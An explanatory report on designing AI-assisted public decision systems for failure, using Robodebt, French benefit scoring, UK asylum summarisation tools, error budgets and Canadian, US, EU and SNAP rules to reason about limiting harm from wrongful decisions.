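# Robustness and Resilience Engineering for AI-Assisted Public Decision Systems: How to Design for Failure and Experimentation

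## Why public decision systems should be designed to fail well

An AI-assisted public decision system is software that makes or shapes official decisions about people, together with the staff and procedures around it. The software may be a simple comparison of two databases, a statistical model, or a large language model like those behind chatbots. Governments use these systems to pay or stop benefits, choose whom to inspect, and prioritise claims, and some of the systems will go wrong. Engineers who run aircraft, power stations and websites have long worked to keep failures small and short. Their work led to reliability engineering, which measures failures and makes them rarer or briefer, and resilience engineering, which studies how organisations cope with problems nobody planned for.

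The simplest of these systems is a data match, which compares two sets of records and flags the differences. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, compared tax records with welfare records to find people the state had overpaid. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces many of its errors to the assumption that people earn their yearly income evenly through the year. Under that assumption, someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no wage would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of the claim, and so to owe money.

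A risk score uses past cases to estimate how likely it is that something is wrong with a file. In France, Caf's *Note explicative datamining* describes a model that helps inspectors at the local family benefits offices find the files most likely to contain large overpayments. The national fund, CNAF, began using a new version in January 2026 and says it helps target checks and should also identify families the offices have underpaid. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) describes a legal challenge to the scoring on the grounds that it singles out the most disadvantaged. The case has been before France's highest administrative court since October 2024.

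Language models mostly serve as assistants in public decisions. The British Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers one tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews and another that finds and summarises policy on claimants' countries of origin. Specialists read every interview summary before the pilot used it and rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. The policy tool went into full use in July 2025 and the interview tool in April 2026. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, warn that both tools can leave out facts that matter to a claim because they write new text instead of retrieving existing text.

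Under full automation, a system's output takes effect even if no official acts, whereas decision support changes nothing for the person until an official does. The Home Office classes its summaries as decision support. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament in April 2026, in an answer that Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) reproduces, that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim. Robodebt moved from decision support to full automation. Before 2015, officials investigated some of the mismatches, gathering more evidence until they were satisfied that a person owed money. Under the new scheme, a mismatch triggered a letter, and if the recipient did not reply, the agency raised a debt.

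Decision support lowers but does not remove the risk of a wrongful adverse decision, meaning one that takes something from, or burdens, a person who was entitled to be left alone. A caseworker who follows every procedure can still refuse a valid claim because the summary they relied on left out a fact.

### Reliability, robustness and resilience

Reliability is how consistently a system has done what it should. Robustness is the ability to keep working correctly under disturbances its designers foresaw, and resilience is the ability to notice, absorb, repair and learn from failures, including unforeseen ones. For example, the reliability of a benefits office that gets income figures from employers is the share of months in which it paid the right amounts. The office is robust to late data if its designers expected occasional delays and its software uses the previous month's figure when they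 happen. If a payroll company unexpectedly starts reporting yearly bonuses as monthly wages, and the software wrongly cuts benefits as a result, the office's resilience depends on whether someone notices the odd cases, stops the cuts, pays the money back and changes the check.

*Resilience Engineering and Indicators of Resilience* (Herrera, 2018) cites a review that counted more than 300 definitions of resilience. Woods (2015) sorts the technical uses into four groups, three of which matter most for a public agency. Rebound is returning to normal after a shock. Robustness, which some writers simply call resilience, is absorbing known disturbances. Graceful extensibility is the ability to keep performing when events push a system past the limits of its design. The fourth group concerns how whole networks stay adaptable over long periods. David Woods, who helped found resilience engineering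 in the early 2000s after several NASA accidents, usually uses "resilience" to mean graceful extensibility.

Brittleness is a sudden collapse in performance at the edge of what a system can handle. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, argues that optimisation makes systems more brittle. As organisations tune a system to be faster and cheaper, average performance rises, but so does the proportion of failures that are very large. A good past record therefore offers limited reassurance. In a 2021 interview with Increment, *Dr. David D. Woods*, Woods describes reliability as a record of the past that is useful only so far as the future resembles it. For public decision systems it may not, because benefit rules, labour markets and employers' software all change.

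Erik Hollnagel, who wrote some of the field's first precepts with Woods, defines resilience by what an organisation does. Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, names four abilities:

- **Respond.** The organisation must detect that something has happened, judge that it is serious enough to need an answer, know what to do, and have the people and money to do it in time.
- **Monitor.** It must watch its own performance and its surroundings for signs that come before trouble. A count of successful appeals comes after the harm; a sudden rise in benefit reductions from one data source may come before most of it.
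- **Learn.** It must change its behaviour because of experience. Filling a database with incidents does not count, and successes and near misses deserve study too, since they vastly outnumber the failures.
- **Anticipate.** It must think beyond current operations, to a new law, for instance, or a jump in the number of claimants.

Hollnagel judges that every organisation puts some effort into responding, many put some into learning, fewer monitor steadily, and very few work seriously at anticipating. He offers no survey to support this ranking, but an agency might use it to decide where to look first for its own gaps.

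Hollnagel's definition makes resilience the ability to sustain "required operations" in expected and unexpected conditions. The focus on operations needs care in government, because a system can keep operating while it produces bad outcomes. Robodebt kept sending letters and raising debts, so a manager who watched only its operations would have thought it was working well. Engineers call this silent failure. Governance International's *What is resilience?* adapts a definition from the public management scholars Tony Bovaird and Barry Quirk that suits public services better. It defines resilience as the capacity to recover from a disturbance and reach "the same or higher outcomes", so a payment system that runs smoothly while underpaying people has already failed.

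### Rarer failures or shorter ones

Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley and at the search company Inktomi, set out the trade-off between preventing failures and fixing them quickly. Brewer (2001), in *Lessons from Giant-Scale Services*, starts from uptime, the fraction of time for which a website is handling traffic:

uptime = (MTBF − MTTR) / MTBF

MTBF, the mean time between failures, is the average time from the start of one failure to the start of the next. MTTR, the mean time to repair, is the average time that a failure lasts. With 100 days between failures and 10 days to repair each one, uptime is (100 − 10) / 100, or 90%. Halving the repair time to 5 days raises uptime to 95%, and so does doubling the interval to 200 days while repairs still take 10. Uptime depends only on the ratio of MTTR to MTBF, so cutting repair time by some factor raises uptime exactly as much as lengthening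 the interval by the same factor.

Shortening repairs is much easier than making failures rarer. Brewer points out that to confirm that a component fails only once a week, engineers must test it for well over a week under realistic load, and start again whenever it fails. They can measure a repair in minutes, try an improvement and measure again. New features also tend to make failures more frequent but hardly affect repair time. Brewer's advice was to concentrate on repair time and "apply best effort" to the interval between failures.

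The same reasoning holds for a benefits system, over longer periods. To show that its failures now come every 200 days instead of every 100, an agency would need about 1,000 days to see five of them, by which time the law would probably have changed. To show that it can repair a fault in five days, it can plant one in a test copy of the system and time the staff. Brewer called the article an "experience" piece, drawn from 15 to 20 very large sites, much of whose data was proprietary. The argument rests on a practitioner's judgement about what is easy to improve, because the formula itself is only arithmetic.

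The formula fits public decisions only if the length of a failure is split into the time to detect it and the time to repair it. Website operators usually know about an outage within minutes, so Brewer could treat the length of a failure as the length of the repair. A wrong benefit decision, however, can stand for months before anyone recognises it. Detection time runs from the first wrong decision until someone able to act knows of the fault. Repair time runs from then until the agency has stopped the fault and put things right for the people affected. If eight of Brewer's ten days pass before anyone notices, faster repair can save at most two.

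Leventov's essay *What can the state learn from reliability and ML engineering?*, on the blog Engineering Ideas, applies Brewer's point to the state. It begins with the historian Niall Ferguson's comparison of two responses to COVID. According to Ferguson, the American disease control agency had made detailed plans for particular threats, then made testing for the new virus harder. Taiwan, used to threats of every kind from China, reacted to the first news at once, with tests, contact tracing and digital quarantine within weeks. Leventov says Brewer made "exactly the same point" twenty years earlier, and concludes that governments should prioritize fast detection and response over trying to avoid failure.

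The two points are related but distinct. Ferguson favours general alertness over precise plans when deciding what to prepare for, while Brewer is concerned with where an hour of engineering effort brings the most benefit. A state could be quick to repair the faults on its list and helpless against any others. A comparison of two countries in one pandemic also establishes little about benefit offices. Brewer's argument supports Leventov's conclusion better, because public rules change constantly and long intervals between failures are hard to verify. Leventov also compares an over-detailed constitution to an overfitted model, one that matches its training data so closely that it does badly on anything new, and the analogy applies equally to eligibility logic written around last year's cases.

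### Scattered errors and errors that strike together

Caseworkers and software go wrong in different ways. Caetano and colleagues observe that people are prone to fatigue, emotion, bias and self-interest. A tired official may misread one file, but software follows its instructions exactly, at a scale no office could match, so a wrong line of code causes errors in every file to which it applies. Engineers call this a common-cause error, a single fault that makes many decisions wrong at once.

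Suppose an agency decides 10,000 cases a year, and each has a 2% chance of a wrong decision, independent of the others. The expected number of errors is 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically is from that average, is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. In nearly every year, the agency will make between about 160 and 240 mistakes.

Now suppose one shared rule decides all 10,000 cases and has a 2% chance of being wrong for everyone. The expected number of errors is still 200, but the actual number is either 0 or 10,000, with a standard deviation of 10,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 1,400.

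Real offices lie between these cases. Caseworkers share training, guidance and prejudices, so their errors are never fully independent. If errors in any two cases have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9,999ρ, so a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 14 to about 141.

| 10,000 cases, 2% chance of error in each | Expected errors | Standard deviation | What usually happens |
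|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 200 | 14 | Close to 200 errors every time |
| Correlation of 0.01 between cases | 200 | about 141 | Errors vary widely from one run to the next |
| One rule for all cases | 200 | 1,400 | No errors 98 times in 100, and 10,000 otherwise |

An agency can therefore learn little about its risk of disaster from an average error rate or a clean record. If it introduced ten separate rules, each with this 2% risk, it would have an 82% chance (0.98 to the power of ten) of seeing no trouble, and its managers could easily take that as proof of good design.

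Automation also removes some of the people who used to catch bad rules. Caetano and colleagues note that front-line staff routinely apply common sense and discretion, and that people hurt by a decision can tell them directly. According to Woods, one reason agencies undervalue this work is that the job looks easy when staff adapt well, and the trouble they prevent leaves no trace. Managers who see only departures from procedure may then tighten compliance or automate the procedure, removing the adjustments that kept it working.

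Common-cause errors do have one advantage, which is that they are easier to trace. An agency has to discover two hundred scattered mistakes one at a time, and it may never find most of them. When one faulty rule caused all the mistakes, the agency only has to discover the rule. If it has kept a record of every case to which it applied the rule, it can then find everyone affected, including people who never complained.

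### Where the analogy with web services breaks

Someone whose search fails can try again, but someone whose benefit stops may miss the rent. Uptime does not capture this difference, or how many people a failure affects. To account for the number of people affected, Brewer preferred to measure yield, the share of queries a service completes, because a second of downtime affects far more queries at the busiest hour than at night. But yield counts a completed query even if the answer is wrong.

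For public decisions a better first measure is

harm = people affected × days until repair

where the days run from the wrong decision to the moment when the agency has restored the person's position. Take two faults, each of which recurs every 100 days and lasts 10. Both leave the system with an uptime of 90%. If one touches 200 people and the other 10,000, the first does 2,000 person-days of harm each time and the second 100,000. The formula also shows something that Brewer's does not: an agency can cut harm by limiting how many people a new system may touch, even if it can neither prevent the fault nor fix it any faster.

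The two factors are linked because more wrong decisions take longer to correct. Suppose staff must reopen wrong decisions by hand and can handle 50 a day. They clear 200 cases in four days, and the average wait of two days adds up to 400 person-days of harm. Clearing 10,000 cases takes 200 days, and the average wait of 100 days adds up to a million person-days. Fifty times as many victims suffer 2,500 times the total harm. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) calls this condition saturation, meaning that current demands use up all of a system's capacity to respond and leave none for new ones. A faulty rule that swamps the appeals desk also delays unrelated appeals.

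Counting person-days understates the harm an agency causes because it treats every day and every person alike. A family with savings may get through a month without payment that leaves another family in arrears. Caetano and colleagues report that Robodebt did the most harm to disadvantaged people with irregular incomes, who were both the most likely to receive a false debt and the least able to bear one.

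Some of the harm is immediate and permanent. After a class action, the Australian government agreed to repay more than 750 million dollars and to cancel more than 1.7 billion dollars in unlawful debts, but this could not undo the months of distress or the damage to people's mental health. A slightly fuller formula would assign each person a fixed amount of harm *a* that no repair removes, plus an amount *b* for every day of delay, so that total harm equals people × (*a* + *b* × days). If the permanent part equals five days of delay, cutting repair from ten days to five reduces the harm by a third instead of half. If a wrong asylum refusal ends with a person's removal to the country they fled, nearly all the harm is permanent. Brewer's advice to make do with best effort on prevention fails in such cases, because even a fast repair can undo very little of the harm.

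### Avoiding failure or planning for it

Many people in government would say that an agency's job is to avoid failure, not plan for it. Citizens cannot switch to another provider, they would argue, and an agency that budgets for mistakes has decided in advance to wrong somebody, even if its error budget has a fixed limit and consequences for exceeding it. The view has support in management theory. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Managing and Communicating Risks Effectively Can Enable Mission Performance* (2013) summarises a framework by Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes that separates preventable risks, which an organisation can control or avoid, from strategic risks, which it takes on for some gain, and external risks, which it can only prepare for. Preventable risks include unlawful acts and breakdowns in routine operations.

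Robodebt supports this view. People knew before the launch that the assumption behind income averaging was often wrong. The legal fault was also there from the start, because the law required the agency to be satisfied that a debt existed, and a data match alone could not establish that. A lawyer with the power to block the launch would have done more good than any repair afterwards, however fast. Talk of learning from failure could also excuse a careless launch, with officials learning from mistakes that harm claimants.

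Bovaird and Quirk (2013), in *Reducing Public Risk and Improving Public Resilience*, wrote the best-known answer to the avoidance view in British local government. They argue that agencies that seem to be avoiding failure are often avoiding blame. Traditional risk management grew out of financial audit, and it leads agencies to protect politicians, managers and staff more carefully than the people who use the service. Bovaird and Quirk list four ways an agency can respond to risk: choose safer activities; reduce the hazards around it; build resilience into the whole service, including its users and their communities; or practise "risk enablement", which means choosing an appropriate level of risk instead of assuming that the lowest is always best. They say public bodies rely too heavily on the first two, which are both forms of prevention and leave an agency with little to offer once prevention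 has failed.

Bovaird and Quirk's strongest point is that avoiding risk does not eliminate it. Service users already live with considerable risk, and public interventions have only ever reduced it to a limited extent. An agency that refuses to try a new system keeps the familiar errors and delays of the old one. Bovaird and Quirk expect a different mix of risks, chosen by users and communities rather than by agency leaders with their own interests to protect, and deny that they want radically more risk.

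Bovaird and Quirk only partly answer the objection. They give no measurements, call their own approach "tentative and unproven", and wrote in 2013 about austerity and shrinking services, not about automated decisions. They build most on adult safeguarding in social care, where professionals help a vulnerable adult weigh a risk that the person wants to take, such as living alone. That person takes part in the choice and stands to gain from it, unlike a claimant whose income an agency has averaged without asking. Bovaird and Quirk's argument applies to public decision systems only as far as the people who would suffer from an error have had some say in setting the limit on it, and they leave open how an agency should arrange that.

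Budget pressure also works against their proposal. *Building resilience in government using data science*, by Bennett, Dorobantu and colleagues, cites Christopher Hood's division of administrative values into economy, fairness and resilience. Hood held that no single design can satisfy all three. The paper argues that from the 1980s many Western governments chose economy, cut the slack out of their organisations and lost resilience as a result. Staff kept ready to reopen 10,000 cases look like waste in any year when no rule fails. An agency that automates in order to shed those staff loses much of its capacity to repair errors, so it should hold the new system to the stricter standard of avoiding them.

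## Deciding what may be put at risk and how many errors to allow

Before an agency tests an automated system on real people, it has to choose which decisions the trial may affect and how many wrongful decisions will stop the trial. It has to choose the eligible decisions first, because some mistakes do so much damage that even one would be unacceptable in an experiment.

### Sorting decisions by the harm a mistake would do

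Four properties of a decision matter most: how severe a mistake would be, whether the agency could reverse it, how many people it would affect, and how long they could wait for a correction. The fuller formula for harm, people × (*a* + *b* × days), accounts for all four, where *a* is the permanent harm to each person and *b* is the harm per day. Severity raises both *a* and *b*. Irreversible decisions have a large *a*, and decisions about money that people need this week have a large *b*.

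The agency's records are a poor guide to whether the harm from a decision can be undone. An office can reinstate a cancelled benefit in a minute, but by then a claimant who missed the rent may have lost the flat. People also differ in how long they can wait, so the agency should classify each decision by its effect on the claimants it would harm most. A two-week delay is severe if one family in twenty would run out of food, even if most families would barely notice it.

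| Decision | What a mistake does | Can the agency reverse it? | Can people wait? | Live trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which staff open claims for a one-off grant | Delays some payments | Mostly | Usually | Yes |
| Choice of files for inspection | Costs time and causes worry | Partly | Usually | Yes, with a cap on numbers |
| Recovery of an alleged overpayment | Takes money and causes distress | The money only | Some can | Only if the agency collects nothing until an official confirms the debt |
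| Stopping a family's main income | Leads to arrears, hunger or eviction | The money only | No | Only if payments continue during a dispute |
| Refusing asylum, followed by removal | Exposes the person to persecution | No | No | No |

An agency can sometimes move a decision into a safer class by changing the procedure around it. If an official must confirm a debt before anyone collects it, a false debt still frightens people but does not take their money. No procedure makes removal to a dangerous country reversible, so the software's output should not influence a refusal that could lead to removal during an experiment. The agency can still learn from shadow running, in which the system scores real cases and nobody acts on the scores. It can also let the system act only in the claimant's favour, approving clear cases and passing the rest to staff, so that most errors cost the treasury money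 rather than deprive a family of its income.

### How existing rules sort decisions

Canada's federal rules use reversibility to classify automated decision systems. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, officials place each system in one of four impact levels before it goes live. Level I decisions usually have brief, reversible effects, Level III decisions have continuing effects that are difficult to reverse, and Level IV decisions have irreversible and perpetual effects. Under the 2023 text, software may decide Level I and II cases without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A Level III system also needs approval from the department's deputy head, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. The government has since renumbered the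 Directive, but guidance from May 2026 still ties the extent of human involvement to the impact level.

Officials find the level by filling in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points. A system that scores 51% to 75% of those points is Level III, and one that scores higher is Level IV. Another 41 questions cover safeguards, and a project that earns at least 80% of the points for them may deduct 15% from its risk score.

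When points are added up, low scores on some questions can hide a grave answer to another. The questions on impact, including reversibility and duration, carry at most 52 points, and the question on the type of decision carries 8. A system that scored the maximum on both and nothing elsewhere would have 60 points out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. Real projects also collect points for personal data and other risks, so such an extreme result is unlikely, but low scores elsewhere still dilute a high impact score. The deduction can also lower a system's level. A raw score of 88 is 52%, which is Level III, but the deduction reduces it to about 75, or 44%, which is Level II, where no human needs to take part. Under the instructions, officials who do not know an answer choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance makes a system look safer. An agency that borrows the questionnaire would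 do better to treat irreversibility as a bar that no other answer can offset.

The Canadian scheme is usefully broad. Its definition of an automated decision system includes rule-based software, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the scheme applies even when an officer makes the final decision. The scheme excludes systems in test environments, but a pilot that affects real claims presumably counts as production.

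*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets the rules for American federal agencies. It classes AI as high-impact, with or without human oversight, when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as a person's rights, safety or access to services. Several uses are presumed high-impact, including judging eligibility for benefits, detecting benefit fraud, deciding benefit penalties and preparing risk assessments of asylum seekers.

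Before they deploy a high-impact system, agencies must test it and write an impact assessment. A colleague from outside the project must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. Agencies must also monitor the system, offer a timely human review and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe. Vought gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document all this and required them to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply, although an agency's chief AI officer may waive individual requirements.

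A pilot is exempt from these practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt in and out where possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. The exemption makes experiments easier, but it relaxes the safeguards at the stage when an agency knows least about its system. The memorandum does not define "limited" numerically, so an agency could set its own cap on the number of people affected and its own error budget.

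The European Union's AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*) sorts systems by purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It suggests backup and fail-safe plans for this. Providers must declare how accurate their systems are, but the article sets no maximum error rate. Public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system.

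As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies. They were due to start for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. It also set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Those authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains, but they cannot yet use them to enforce the high-risk duties.

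Public authorities whose systems are already in service by December 2027 have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they make significant changes to the design. An office that launches a benefits model in November 2027 therefore has about 32 months longer than one that launches a month later. The rule gives authorities a reason to rush a launch and may discourage substantial redesign afterwards, even to fix a fault.

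Robodebt, CNAF's risk score and the Home Office's interview summaries were never subject to all three sets of rules, but comparing them with each set shows how much the definitions matter.

| Type of system | Canada's Directive | US memorandum | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data match with fixed rules, like Robodebt | Covered | Outside, since people wrote all the rules | Probably outside, for the same reason |
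| Statistical score that picks files for checks, like CNAF's | Covered | Presumed high-impact if officials act mainly on the score | Open to argument, because an inspector still decides |
| Language model that summarises asylum interviews | Covered | Presumed high-impact if the summary is a principal basis for the decision | High-risk, unless it qualifies for an exemption for preparatory tasks |

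The American and European rules therefore probably don't cover the simplest type of software in the table, which produced Robodebt's debts. An agency that wants to limit harm should classify decisions by what they can do to a person, whatever technology produces them.

### Turning a target into a number of errors

For the decisions that remain open to a trial, the agency needs a limit on mistakes. Engineers at Google developed a method for setting one. Google's *Implementing SLOs* defines a service level indicator as, usually, the number of good events divided by the number of all events, such as the share of requests that a website answers successfully. A service level objective, or SLO, is the target for that ratio. The error budget is 100% minus the target.

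*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) applies this to a mobile game that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks. With a target of 99.9%, the budget is 0.1%, or 1,000 errors. If errors over the previous four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes and releases, except urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service meets its target again. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must analyse it and adopt at least one top-priority fix.

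Google uses error budgets to settle a recurring dispute between developers and reliability engineers over how much testing is enough. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, the two groups disagree because managers judge developers largely on how fast they release new features and reliability engineers on how stable the service is. An agreed number, measured by a monitoring system that belongs to neither side, replaces the negotiation. When developers see the budget running low, they start asking for more tests. The arrangement works only if engineers have real authority to stop launches. A government project has the same conflict when ministers judge the project team on savings or launch dates while appeals staff see the mistakes.

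Google's engineers call 100% reliability the wrong target, for reasons that only partly apply to government. They point out that components will sometimes fail whatever anyone does, and that a service that must never fail can never change, which are both true for an agency too. They also argue that users whose phones work 99% of the time cannot tell a service that is 99.99% reliable from one that is 99.999% reliable. This argument does not apply to an agency, because a person whose benefit wrongly stops notices it, however rarely it happens to others.

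For a benefits agency, the events to count are adverse decisions. If it makes 20,000 a quarter and accepts that 1% may be wrongful, its error budget is 200, or about 15 a week over 13 weeks. If staff find 30 wrongful decisions in the first week and that pace holds, the budget will run out in under seven weeks. The agency can act after that first week, when errors are already running at about twice the tolerable rate, instead of waiting for the end of the quarter.

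An error target set as a share of all decisions can hide a high error rate among adverse ones. If the agency makes 200,000 decisions and allows errors in 1% of them, it could wrong 2,000 people, a tenth of everyone with an adverse decision, and still meet its target. Counting only known errors also leaves out people who never complain. If appeals reveal only a quarter of the wrongful decisions, 30 known errors mean 120 in total, which would use up the error budget in 12 days. An agency therefore has to estimate the total from random audits, which fully re-examine cases picked by chance.

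Thurgood's 20% rule is especially useful for common-cause errors. In the example, it would require an investigation as soon as a single fault had wronged more than 40 people, even if most of the error budget was unused. Without it, a quarter in which one faulty decision rule affected 150 people could look normal.

The most serious errors should have a separate error budget. Google's engineers compare a contacts application that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, and say they would take the whole service down while they investigated the leak. A public agency can likewise set a budget of zero for the gravest and least reversible mistakes, so that a single confirmed case stops the system.

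### Separate budgets for different groups

A system can stay within its overall error budget while wronging people in one group far more often than people in another. Suppose that 18,000 of the 20,000 decisions concern people with steady incomes and 2,000 concern people with irregular ones, and that the system wrongs 100 people in each group. The overall error rate is 1%, but the rate is 0.56% for people with steady incomes and 5%, nine times as high, for people with irregular incomes. With separate budgets of 180 and 20, errors in the smaller group would use up its allowance in the third week.

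Robodebt hit people with irregular incomes hardest, so an agency that matches income data should give them their own error budget. Groups protected by anti-discrimination law need one too, but the agency may have no record of traits such as ethnicity or disability. The European regulation of July 2026 eases this problem by allowing organisations that build or use AI systems to process such sensitive data exceptionally and under strict conditions, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Error counts for small groups will still be unstable, since a rise from one error a week to three may be chance.

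### Who sets the figure and what happens when it runs out

At Google, the product's owner sets the target, and everyone with a stake in the service must approve it. The *Implementing SLOs* chapter says this owner must have the power to trade new features against reliability. In government, that person should be an official senior to both the project team and the appeals staff, or a minister for the most serious decisions, as in Canada's approvals for Levels III and IV. The agency should publish the target before the trial and consult organisations that represent claimants, because the people who would bear the errors otherwise have no say in how many are allowed. Someone outside the project should count the errors.

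The error rate of the existing process is a natural starting point for the limit. If 3% of caseworkers' refusals are wrong, a limit of 1% would require the trial to improve on that, and a limit of 5% would need an explanation. But the existing rate should not become the limit by default, since that would let an agency that has always made many mistakes keep making them. Google lets teams loosen a target when they have trouble launching new features. A public agency should rule this out during a trial, or the limit will be raised whenever errors get close to it.

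When an agency's error budget runs out, it should halt the system's adverse decisions and hand the cases to staff until the cause is known. Google halts changes instead. Thurgood estimates that changes cause about 70% of Google's outages, so halting them removes the most likely cause while the service keeps running. If a benefits agency only froze its software, a faulty rule already in place would go on producing wrongful decisions. Google's engineers also describe slowing down or rolling back releases as the budget runs low. An agency can similarly cut the number of cases the system handles when, say, half the budget is gone in the first month.

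Errors that start outside the agency should count in full. If a payroll company sends wrong figures, the agency may reasonably blame the company, but claimants still lose their money. Google also counts network failures outside a team's control against that team's error budget.

### Limiting how long the harm may last

An error budget limits how many people a system may wrong, but not how long each of them waits for a correction. If the system wrongs 200 people, the harm is 1,000 person-days when each error lasts five days and 18,000 when each lasts 90, yet both cases count the same against the budget.

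As *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) explains, British financial regulation requires banks and other regulated firms to identify their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the maximum tolerable duration or extent of a disruption. Firms must then show that they could stay within it under severe but plausible conditions, such as the loss of a major supplier. The obligation has applied in full since 2025. Failures are expected, so the rules focus on how soon the service is restored.

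Shelby's main criticism is that firms usually measure a tolerance by the length of an outage. This misses silent failures, such as a credit model that scores everyone on time but becomes steadily less accurate as its applicants change. Shelby proposes that firms define beforehand how inaccurate the output may become before they treat the service as failed.

For public decisions, a tolerance works best as a promise about each person, for example that nobody entitled to a main income will go without it for more than five working days. The agency must count those days from the wrong decision. If it counted from when it discovered the mistake, a fault could go unnoticed for six months without breaking the limit.

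### An error limit already in law: American food assistance

The United States has long had something close to an error budget in its Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, while state agencies decide who receives them and how much. The payment error rate measures the accuracy of the states' decisions by adding overpayments and underpayments together, so the two do not cancel, and dividing the total by the money paid out. *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), by APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, stresses that the rate is not a fraud rate.

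The measurement is far better than most agencies have for their automated decisions. Each year every state reviews a random sample of households that receive SNAP, as FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, describes. According to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, the federal agriculture department then reviews a subsample of the same cases and combines both sets of findings by regression, a statistical method that corrects the state's figures for the gap between state and federal reviewers. The regulations in eCFR, the online code of federal rules, divide the corrected average error by the average benefit. In simplified form:

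corrected error = *y* + *b* (*X* − *x*)

Here *y* is the average error federal reviewers find in the subsample, *x* is the average state reviewers find in those same cases, *X* is the state's average across its whole sample, and *b* describes how closely federal findings follow state findings. Suppose federal reviewers find an average overpayment of $20, state reviewers find $16 in the same cases and $18 in the full sample, and *b* is 1. The corrected figure is $20 + 1 × ($18 − $16) = $22. If the average benefit is $200, the overpayment rate is 11%. A state gains little by reviewing its own files leniently, because federal reviewers can detect the leniency in the subsample.

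USDA (2026) put the national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, against a threshold of 6%. The rate excludes errors below USDA's tolerance for small amounts. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, divide it into 9.28% in overpayments and 1.33% in underpayments. State rates ranged from 2.47% in South Dakota to 23.15% in Alaska.

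The budget law of July 2025 tied large costs for states to these error rates. From 1 October 2027, states must pay part of SNAP benefits themselves, on a scale set out in Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026). For the first year, states may use either their 2025 or their 2026 rate.

| State's payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays | States in this band, 2025 rates |
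|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 |
| Above 13.32% | None until at least the 2029 fiscal year | 6, and the District of Columbia |

Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate the total bill at about $9 billion in the first year. They work at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the change, but the incentives they describe follow from the scale itself. California has a rate of 10.93% and an estimated bill of $1.9 billion. Getting below 10% would cut that bill by a third, or more than $600 million. New York, at 13.18%, would owe about $1.15 billion, but it would have owed nothing that year if it had made enough additional errors to reach 13.33%. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86%, the biggest improvement in the country, and may owe $100 million as a result. Alaska's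 rate is more than three times New Jersey's, but it owes nothing for now because of the delay for the worst performers.

The incentive that matters most for claimants arises because the rate covers only households that receive SNAP, so a state that wrongly refuses an eligible family adds nothing to it. Suppose a caseworker thinks a claim for $200 a month is 90% likely to be valid. If the caseworker approves it, the expected error is 10% of $200, or $20, and it counts against the state. If the caseworker refuses it, the expected loss to the family is $180, and none of it counts. Because the rate is a share of the money paid out, refusal improves a state's figure only when the claim is more doubtful than the state's average. Refusing this claim would give a state with a rate of 9% a lower expected rate than approving it, while the reverse is true for a state with a rate of 12%. As a state's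 rate falls, it therefore gains an incentive to refuse claims that are less doubtful.

The data for a fairer rule already exist. The Code of Federal Regulations (*7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C*) requires states to sample active cases and, separately, negative cases, in which the state refused or ended benefits. Errors in the negative sample count toward a separate measure, the Case and Procedural Error Rate, but carry no comparable penalty.

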